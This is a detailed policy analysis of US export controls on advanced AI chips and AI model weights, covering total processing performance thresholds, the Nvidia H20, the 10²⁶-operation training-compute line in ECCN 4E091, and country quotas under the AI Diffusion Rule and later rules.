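| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Paragraph |
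|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | None |

The A800 and H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the chips they were based on, so the new rule covered both. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's but only about 15% of its 16-bit speed. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 line, and its density is just under 3.2, the level at which paragraph .b also covers chips with a lower TPP. A customer would need about seven H20s to match the theoretical speed of one H100, which makes training slow and expensive but still possible.

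BIS also tried to regulate whole clusters. Since October 2022 it has required a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go into a "supercomputer" in China. The definition covers systems that reach 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. One company objected that a Chinese operator could sign an honest statement about a small installation, then quietly enlarge the installation with other suppliers' parts. The exporter would have to keep asking every Chinese computer centre what it had added.

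### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate but not how fast it can read data from memory, which often matters more for running a trained model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory.

A model with 70 billion weights stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times per second and produce at most 57 tokens in that time. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can produce about 48. Arithmetic speed hardly limits either chip, since each token takes roughly 140 billion operations and the H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for more than 2,000 tokens. For a single user, the H20, which needed no export licence, is therefore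 faster than the H100, which China could not buy.

The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the weights once and apply them to every user's request. On the same simple assumptions, which ignore the other data a model keeps in memory, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests. The H100 is also far better at processing long prompts and at training. The H20 was thus a good chip for one important purpose, but its TPP did not reflect this.

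The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought memory into the controls in stages. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, if it delivers more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack's area. This kept Chinese chip designers from buying the memory separately, but it did not restrict the H20, which Nvidia sold with the memory already installed. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

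In January 2026 memory bandwidth became a published parameter for whole chips. To qualify for the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security opened for China, a chip must stay below ceilings on both TPP and total memory bandwidth. Unlike the October 2022 rule, this test does not let a designer qualify by cutting one property and keeping the other.

The definition also prevents manufacturers from evading the limit by moving memory off the package. It counts all the bandwidth between the chip and its working memory, wherever the memory sits and however the chip reaches it, unless the figure for the chip's outside connections already includes that bandwidth. Applicants must also declare the connection bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with the chip and the chip's peak power consumption. These have no ceiling, but the independent laboratory that tests the shipment must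 confirm the declared bandwidth and memory. BIS had thus returned to the kind of measure it rejected in 2006 as too hard to define. One difference is that a company seeking a licence to sell a particular chip has good reason to hand over the confidential data.

### Bright lines and vaguer tests

A numerical threshold is easy to apply. The manufacturer can calculate a chip's TPP before production, a laboratory can check it, and a court can decide whether it exceeds 4,800. But a company that knows the threshold can design a chip to fall just below it.

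BIS could instead have required a licence for any chip "useful for training advanced AI". The A800, H800 and H20 would all have needed one, but arguably so would many gaming cards and older data-centre chips, and an exporter could not have known whether those were covered without asking. Such uncertainty can also discourage harmless trade. Commenters on the October 2022 rule warned that small companies, unable to tell whether it covered them, would refuse lawful sales to be safe.

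That rule already contained a fairly vague phrase. It required licences for the chips in 3A090 and for items elsewhere on the control list that would "meet or exceed the performance parameters" of the new entries. Several companies complained that they no longer knew how to classify products such as encryption equipment containing a fast processor. Bureau of Industry and Security staff accepted the point and replaced the phrase with nine named entries. But they refused a request to replace "specially designed" in the new entries with technical parameters, because they needed those words to define what the entries covered.

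The current chip entry also mixes the two methods. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so a weaker chip's status can depend on how its manufacturer advertises it.

A rule can also keep its technical threshold exact but use a presumption to count doubt about the facts against the exporter. A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know how fast the finished product will be, especially if the customer lies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required such factories to treat certain advanced chips as 3A090.a items unless they could show otherwise, for example with a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau narrowed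 the ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026.

The government can also publish a clear threshold and keep the power to restrict chips that comply with it, as it did with the H20. Companies that relied on the threshold bear the cost. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the rules, but expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments for the chip.

The January 2026 rule caps shipments to China at half of American sales of the same product, which is a more precise defence against chips made to fit a threshold. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The rule's summary also limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation does not repeat that condition, though it requires applicants to explain any change in a chip's specifications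 since its launch. BIS can apply the sales cap without judging a designer's motives. However, the cap works only where the same product has a large American market, and a company could still satisfy it by selling a slightly weakened chip in both countries.

### Signs that a parameter has failed

A cluster of products just below a threshold is the clearest warning that companies are designing around it. The H20's TPP was 1.3% below the nearest threshold. After the October 2023 rule covered the ordinary RTX 4090, Nvidia also made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a reported TPP of about 4,700. But the government can also fit a threshold to an existing product. Introl gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of 20,800, about 1% below the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000. The MI325X was already on the market, and BIS named it as an example of a chip the ceiling should allow.

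Frequent revision is a weaker sign, because it may only show that officials are paying attention. The supercomputer thresholds rose seven times in about eight years because they kept falling behind the market, and each increase removed controls from machines that officials thought they could no longer stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also amended its chip rules often, but only the October 2023 rule replaced the main parameter, and it did so to close a gap. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) adjusted two licence exceptions in April 2024, and in February 2025 BIS had to correct the text of 3A090 a month after amending it. If officials keep rewriting a threshold at the same level, it probably measures the wrong thing.

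A parameter also works less well when ordinary shops sell chips with the controlled performance. The RTX 4090 went on sale to gamers in October 2022. Its 8-bit speed of about 661 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of roughly 5,300, more than the A100's. The original rule did not cover it because it lacked a fast connection to other chips. When BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, the card was over the main threshold, and BIS created a licence exception for such chips. Officials should still check what shops sell before they raise a threshold, as the Unisys episode shows. When GAO asked why the Commerce Department had not studied foreign supply itself in 2002, senior officials said the department lacked the resources.

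## Writing a technical parameter for AI models

A limit on chips restricts what a buyer can train, but a control on model weights needs its own parameter, and a file of weights has no property comparable to a chip's speed or area.

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for one narrow kind of AI software, programs specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. The entry covered a program only if the program let a user mark examples of an object, adjusted them for size, colour and rotation, trained a neural network on them and used the network to find the object in other images. It set no numerical limit. Defining software by its functions suits a program with one purpose, but a general-purpose model does too many things for a drafter to list.

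The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose training compute as the technical parameter for general-purpose models. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. It did not cover the models' code or training data. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions "first-of-its-kind".

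### Why the line was 10²⁶

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for two reasons. First, controls on smaller models would not have worked, because developers had already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign companies offered models of similar ability. Second, government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make activities that threaten national security much easier. BIS admitted that some models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities".

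The threshold thus marked the limit of what officials thought they could still contain, much as the supercomputer threshold did in 2002. BIS's estimate of the danger was a forecast, and the agency cited no test showing that a particular hazardous ability appears at 10²⁶ operations.

### Counting the operations

The technical notes to 4E091 explain how to count. When a model processes a piece of training data, each weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. For a language model, whose data come in tokens, this gives a rule of thumb:

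training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. A hypothetical closed model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would exceed it:

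6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those parameters, because the total under the notes includes only the operations a developer needs to perform. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a total about 18 times as high.

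A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes a large cluster. If Nvidia H100 chips achieve 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. The 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced in 2023 would need nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

The count includes all later training, such as fine-tuning, but excludes the collection and curation of data. That exclusion could have created a gap, because a developer can use a strong model to write training data for a weaker one. This practice, a form of distillation, transfers some of the strong model's ability at low cost. BIS therefore added a rule that if more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must count the operations spent generating that data. If the other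 model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must count the operations used to train it too, though no operation counts twice.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Some of the text comes from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If that text accounts for 8% of the new model's operations, the total stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. At 12%, the total rises above 2 × 10²⁶ and the entry covers the new model. The developer could avoid this by using slightly less of the text or by publishing it.

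Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. These attempts are unpublished data that the model generates itself. For example, initial training of a model with 500 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning on five trillion tokens of the model's own attempts adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵. Producing those attempts takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would push the total over the threshold. Training on the attempts accounts for 15% of the training operations, so the 10% rule appears to require the developer to count the operations used to produce them. Below 10%, the notes leave it unclear whether producing the attempts is training or data collection.

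### Open models and the closed models behind them

Note 1 to the entry excluded published weights, for the same reasons that published information is exempt more generally. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Note 2 also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a threshold. The threshold was the number of operations someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the strongest open model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one available for free. The preamble, the explanatory text that precedes the regulation, describes the excluded models as "less powerful" than the strongest open one, but the note compares training operations.

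The difference matters because closed developers may have better methods. If matching the strongest open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be excluded from the controls even if secret techniques had made it far more capable. BIS acknowledged in its preamble that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same compute.

The line set by Note 2 could move up but not down as algorithms improved, because BIS specified that algorithmic improvements should not reduce the number of operations. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model. Exporters had to rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if one existed, or ask BIS to classify the model. They could not run the benchmarks and decide for themselves.

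BIS also allowed companies to train an open model further and keep the result private. The control applied only if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation's figure, which is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶, is binding.

The table shows how the allowance applies in four cases, assuming that the published model is the strongest available and that matching it would take as many operations as its developer used.

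| Published model's operations | Private further training | Total | Allowance | Would 4E091 cover the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No, the total is below 10²⁶ |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.14 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No, the further training is within the allowance |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.75 × 10²⁵ | No, the further training is within the allowance |

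The entry has two items numbered 2, a note and a technical note, and the percentage could refer to either. If it refers to the technical note, the allowance is a quarter of the new model's own total. The four answers are the same under both readings, but the answer in a closer case could depend on which one is used.

### Licences, exceptions and weights made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. It made an exception to the deemed export rule for permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence.

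Law firms' summaries differ on how BIS would have reviewed applications, probably because the preamble is inconsistent. One passage applies a presumption of denial to every application. A later passage applies it only to destinations outside the listed group and applies a presumption of approval to those inside.

Section 742.6(b)(14) of the regulation sets a presumption of denial for an end user whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is outside the listed countries, and sets no presumption for anyone else. This differs from both passages in the preamble. An Indian company asking to store weights in London would have faced a presumption of denial, although the preamble's second passage suggests approval. An American company asking to store them in its own data centre in Shanghai would have needed a licence but faced no stated presumption.

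Most companies from the listed countries would not have applied at all. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, provided they stored them securely. They had to screen staff, keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For the two-terabyte model described earlier, the dividing line is about 127 kilobytes per second:

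2 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds in six months ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster. These conditions required protection where the file was stored, which addressed the weakness that a border check cannot. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet, because BIS added no restriction on that.

A separate foreign direct product rule covered weights made outside the United States. If a French company trained a model in France on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and already subject to American export rules, it would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to Brazil. BIS treated the data centre as a plant and the chips as a major component of it, so the weights produced there were also subject to American rules. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled hardware would not have removed it from the rule. But a developer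 that trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction could have exported the weights freely.

### Withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, GAO notes, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

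The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. In ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, chipmakers, Microsoft and the European Commission objected to the limits on chips and the sorting of countries into tiers, but did not mention weights. 4E091 was withdrawn along with a larger and more unpopular policy, so its withdrawal is poor evidence that a weights control cannot work.

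Formal rescission took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. An earlier government agenda had described that rule as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rescission that removed 4E091 came in November. Because BIS never enforced the entry, the only way to judge the parameter is to compare it with the models developers have built.

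### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can usually do more harm. A developer cannot easily evade a threshold by cutting compute, because doing so would make the model less capable. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Capability tests cost far more than adding up operations, and they can be run only once a model exists.

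BIS relied on similar evidence, noting that developers set a compute budget before training and that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture". The qualification matters because developers constantly change their architectures and training methods.

Heim and Koessler would also give compute a smaller role than 4E091 did, using a threshold to select models for closer examination and other evidence to determine what precautions the developer must take. Under 4E091, a count of operations could lead directly to a presumption of denial. BIS could examine a model's abilities while reviewing an application, but the regulation did not direct it to relax the presumption if the model proved harmless.

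### Where the proxy fails

DeepSeek released its R1 model five days after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. The company had built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, whose initial training used about one-thirtieth of the rule's compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was exempt because DeepSeek published its weights, but the rule would not have controlled a closed model with the same training either.

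Training compute can be a poor guide to capability, even among one company's models. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at its release in February 2025, and outside estimates put its training above 10²⁶ operations. It scored 37% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much smaller o3-mini, which had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 was better at recalling facts, so compute is still informative, but a single total cannot rank models by a particular dangerous skill.

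Like AlphaFold 2, the protein-design model ESM3, released in 2024, falls far below the threshold. Its training took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. A 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 had no equivalent. Whether the lower threshold applies depends on the subject of the training data, which a developer knows before training starts.

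*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed compute threshold. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models had outperformed by 2024.

The speed of that change is disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025, while arguing for tighter chip controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

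If the eight-month rate held, a level of performance that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by November 2026. The 5-to-14-month range gives 5 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁵, and Amodei's rate gives about 8 × 10²⁴. A threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed new models with the abilities that worried officials when they set it.

Some developers may gain more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a fixed threshold would lose effectiveness more slowly against small developers than against large ones.

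More models exceed the threshold each year as developers spend more. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, took between 4 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These counts are uncertain because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

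Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more that have dangerous abilities. BIS could raise the threshold to deal with the first problem or lower it to deal with the second, but no single threshold can deal with both.

Training compute also leaves out the computing used to run a model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzle test, and 87.5% with the same weights but about 172 times as much computing per attempt. An exporter therefore supplies a more capable system when it sends the same weights to a buyer with more chips. Only a control that also depended on the buyer's hardware could account for this.

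Other gaps came from the legal text. A developer could avoid 4E091 by publishing its weights, which would make them available to every country the control was meant to exclude. A foreign company could also set up an American subsidiary and hire an American cloud provider to train a model. The provider's transfer of the weights to the subsidiary inside the United States would not be an export, but the subsidiary could then send them abroad in minutes. BIS listed this arrangement as a warning sign that cloud providers had to investigate, but providers still had to rely largely on what customers said about their plans.

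### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A government could define the controlled item by what a model can do. For example, an entry might cover the weights of any model that substantially improves a non-expert's success at producing a listed pathogen. That capability is much more closely related to the harm than the number of operations used to train the model.

An exporter doesn't need to know whether a model's weights are controlled until the model is finished and about to leave the country, so the model can be tested before export if the weights stay secure in the meantime. The usual objection, that nobody can test a model before training it, is therefore decisive against a control on chips or training runs but less so against a control on weights.

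Getting a reliable answer is harder. Testers would first have to try undoing the model's safety training, since anyone with the weights could do the same. The result also depends on the testers' time and skill. A trial with human volunteers takes weeks or months, and a quick written test may not predict what people can do in a laboratory. If the government publishes the test, developers can train their models to fail it. If it keeps the test secret, exporters cannot classify their own products and would have to submit every serious candidate to a government laboratory.

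Another option is to apply the threshold to the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. Annual spending appears in a company's accounts before the company releases any particular model. It also includes reinforcement learning and research into better methods, which a count of training operations can miss or undervalue.

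Their proposal is meant for regulating companies domestically, and it fits export law less well. Export controls usually still apply to an item after it changes hands. If a large developer sold its weights to a small one, a threshold based on the current holder's spending would no longer cover them. To keep them covered, the drafter would have to permanently control any weights a large developer had produced, including those of small and harmless models. Spending figures also depend on what a company includes. DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for the computing cost of training V3 left out earlier research and experiments.

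A relative threshold would cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the number of licence applications would stay manageable. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and exporters could not work out the threshold without being told. A relative threshold would also stop covering older models as training runs grew, whether or not those models had become safe.

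| Basis of the threshold | What someone must measure | Available before training? | Available before export? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations, from the developer's records | Yes, as a budget | Yes | Misses efficient and specialised models |
| Capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | No, only a forecast | Yes, if testing comes first | Results depend on the tests and the testers |
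| Developer | Annual spending or revenue | Yes | Yes | Does not follow weights to a new holder |
| Relative compute | Operations, and the size of the largest run | Only if the largest run is known | Same | Releases older models regardless of danger |

Combining two measures can help, but the result depends on whether the rule requires both conditions or either one. California's frontier AI law of 2025 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Requiring both conditions protects small companies, but it repeats the weakness of the October 2022 chip rule, since a developer can avoid these duties by keeping either figure below its threshold. Requiring either condition would close that gap but cover many more harmless models.

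A control could instead use the measures in sequence, as Heim and Koessler's argument suggests. The weights of a model above a compute threshold would need a licence unless a government laboratory had tested the model and found no listed dangerous ability. Officials could also test a model below the threshold if they had specific grounds for concern, such as training on pathogen data. Compute, which is easier to measure, would then decide only which models needed testing. This approach could delay every new frontier model that a developer wants to store abroad, and the laboratory would need enough staff and computing power to keep that delay short.

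## Choosing destinations and recipients

After defining the controlled item, a drafter has to decide which recipients an exporter needs a licence to supply. The rule can identify them by the place of delivery, the location of the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company, a person's nationality, or a list of names. American export law uses all four tests, and an exporter needs a licence if any one of them requires it.

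### Four tests and one data centre

Each test can give a different result for the same order. Suppose a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary orders 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Neither company is on a government list, and the data centre employs both Malaysian and Chinese engineers.

| Basis of the test | Deciding fact | Does the order need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
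| Place of delivery | The chips are going to Malaysia | Since 19 November 2026, yes, with case-by-case review; in practice, no before then |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | The parent is in China | Yes, since November 2023, with a presumption of denial |
| Nationality | Some engineers are Chinese citizens | Not for the chips, though disclosing controlled technology to those engineers could need one |
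| Named list | Neither company is listed | No |

The place of delivery is the easiest fact to check because it appears on the shipping documents. But the buyer can send the chips on to another country, and a test based on place does not cover who owns the buyer.

A headquarters test also covers a company's foreign subsidiaries, but it depends on honest information about ownership, which may run through several holding companies. A company can also change how the test classifies it by moving its headquarters. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

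According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the section containing its new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the older test still applied. Guidance settled the question more than a year later, in May 2026.

A named list is precise, but the people behind a listed company can set up a new company. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they held at least half the shares. Within weeks, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended this extension in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*,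 BIS prolonged the suspension in November 2026. During the suspension, listing the Chinese parent in the example would not by itself extend the restrictions to its Malaysian subsidiary.

A drafter who reuses an existing country group also brings in countries that were listed for other reasons. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, two more than TechCrunch counted. They include Haiti, South Sudan and Zimbabwe, which are listed because of arms embargoes and are not serious competitors in AI. A company headquartered in Haiti therefore faces the same test as one headquartered in Beijing.

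### The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories could receive chips under a licence exception if they were also headquartered in the group or in the United States. Countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau, remained largely cut off. The rule capped imports by the middle group, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at about 120 countries.

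Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) gives the cap for each country as 790 million total processing performance (TPP) through the end of 2027. In Nvidia H100 chips, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000 chips

BIS would have presumed approval for applications within the quota. It could also have doubled the quota for a country whose government gave the United States national security assurances. The quota did not depend on population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta, with about half a million.

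A separate exception allowed each buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting towards the country's quota. With 1,700 chips, a buyer would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ training operations, based on the earlier estimate of about 70 million H100 chip-hours. A country's full quota, combined in one cluster, would take about two months. The quotas would therefore have slowed the growth of computing power in the middle group without keeping it below the level at which BIS began to control model weights.

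Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two authorisations for trusted data-centre operators. A universal authorisation let companies from the United States and the 18 allies build data centres in many countries without a separate licence for each. An operator could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

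Companies from the middle group could seek a national authorisation, which covered named locations and had a limit that rose each quarter. Orrick notes that purchases under it did not count towards the country's quota. The White House put the maximum at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the ordinary quota for a whole country. The operator had to meet security and reporting conditions, and the low national quota gave large buyers a strong reason to accept them.

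### Objections and the case for the quotas

Ten European Union members, including Germany, France and Spain, were among the 18 allies. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group. European law lets goods move freely among all 27, but an exporter sending controlled chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have had to comply with the American rule. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, protested. So did the European Commission, which argued that unlimited sales of American chips to the European Union were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

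Industry's main objection was that the rule would drive away customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that buyers in the middle group would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

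Smith's argument was about the long run, because China had few chips to sell at the time. In June 2025 Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all for customers in China. But a government that expected to be short of American chips for a decade might still have helped a Chinese supplier grow.

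Exporters and officials often cannot tell whether a new company in a third country is a real data-centre business or a front. The argument for quotas is that they limit the damage from licensing a front, because even if every licensed buyer in a country turned out to be one, their total purchases would stay below a known figure. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials also argued that advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted large clusters to go to recipients that accepted such conditions.

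This is a good argument for authorising data-centre operators, but a weaker one for sorting countries. A careless operator in an allied country could receive chips under an exception with lighter security duties, while a careful one in Switzerland had to apply for an authorisation. BIS also could not count smuggled chips towards the quota. It never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many operators would have accepted the conditions or how many customers American companies would have lost.

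### Five countries and an exception for American owners

Under the November 2026 rule, by contrast, most countries outside the older restricted groups can receive advanced chips without a licence, and BIS singles out those where it expects diversion. Poland and Switzerland no longer face the caps that the quotas would have imposed. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have no cap either, but they lose the presumption of approval that the quotas offered for a known quantity, so a Malaysian buyer cannot predict how many chips it will get.

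The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the risk of diversion in these five countries "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since a country can be riskier than average and still be acceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. This power matters because smugglers who find Malaysia closed could set up in the Philippines, where exports currently need no licence.

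According to Katten, an exporter using the exception for American-owned recipients must report each month's transactions by the first business day of the following month. If an American company and a Japanese company built identical data centres next to each other in Johor, only the Japanese company's supplier would have to apply for a licence. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Japanese company could have sought a universal authorisation on much the same terms as its American competitor.

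The exception has a security rationale, because American courts and regulators can reach an American parent company and its records. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets. American ownership does not show who is using the chips, so BIS relies on a separate remote-access rule to cover that risk.

Law firms' accounts of the November rule differ on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight say the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going there, unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. Katten and BIS's own summary of the rule mention only the other five countries.

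The difference probably comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) decision in July 2026 to move the UAE from Group D:4, whose members need licences for these chips, to the more favourable Group A:5. The Bureau also gave the UAE's government and approved companies access to chips without a licence. Baker McKenzie explain that a licence was still necessary unless the consignee and every end user had approval.

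BIS set out part of this arrangement only in the preamble. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that the amended regulation created the licence-free route for the weaker chips in paragraph .b but not for the stronger ones in paragraph .a. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the text for the stronger chips, so BIS did not need to name the UAE. Once BIS deleted that requirement in November, the control would no longer have covered the UAE unless the new text named it. The count of five therefore seems to cover only the countries that BIS added for diversion risk, and an exporter should assume that exports to an unapproved buyer in the UAE still need a licence.

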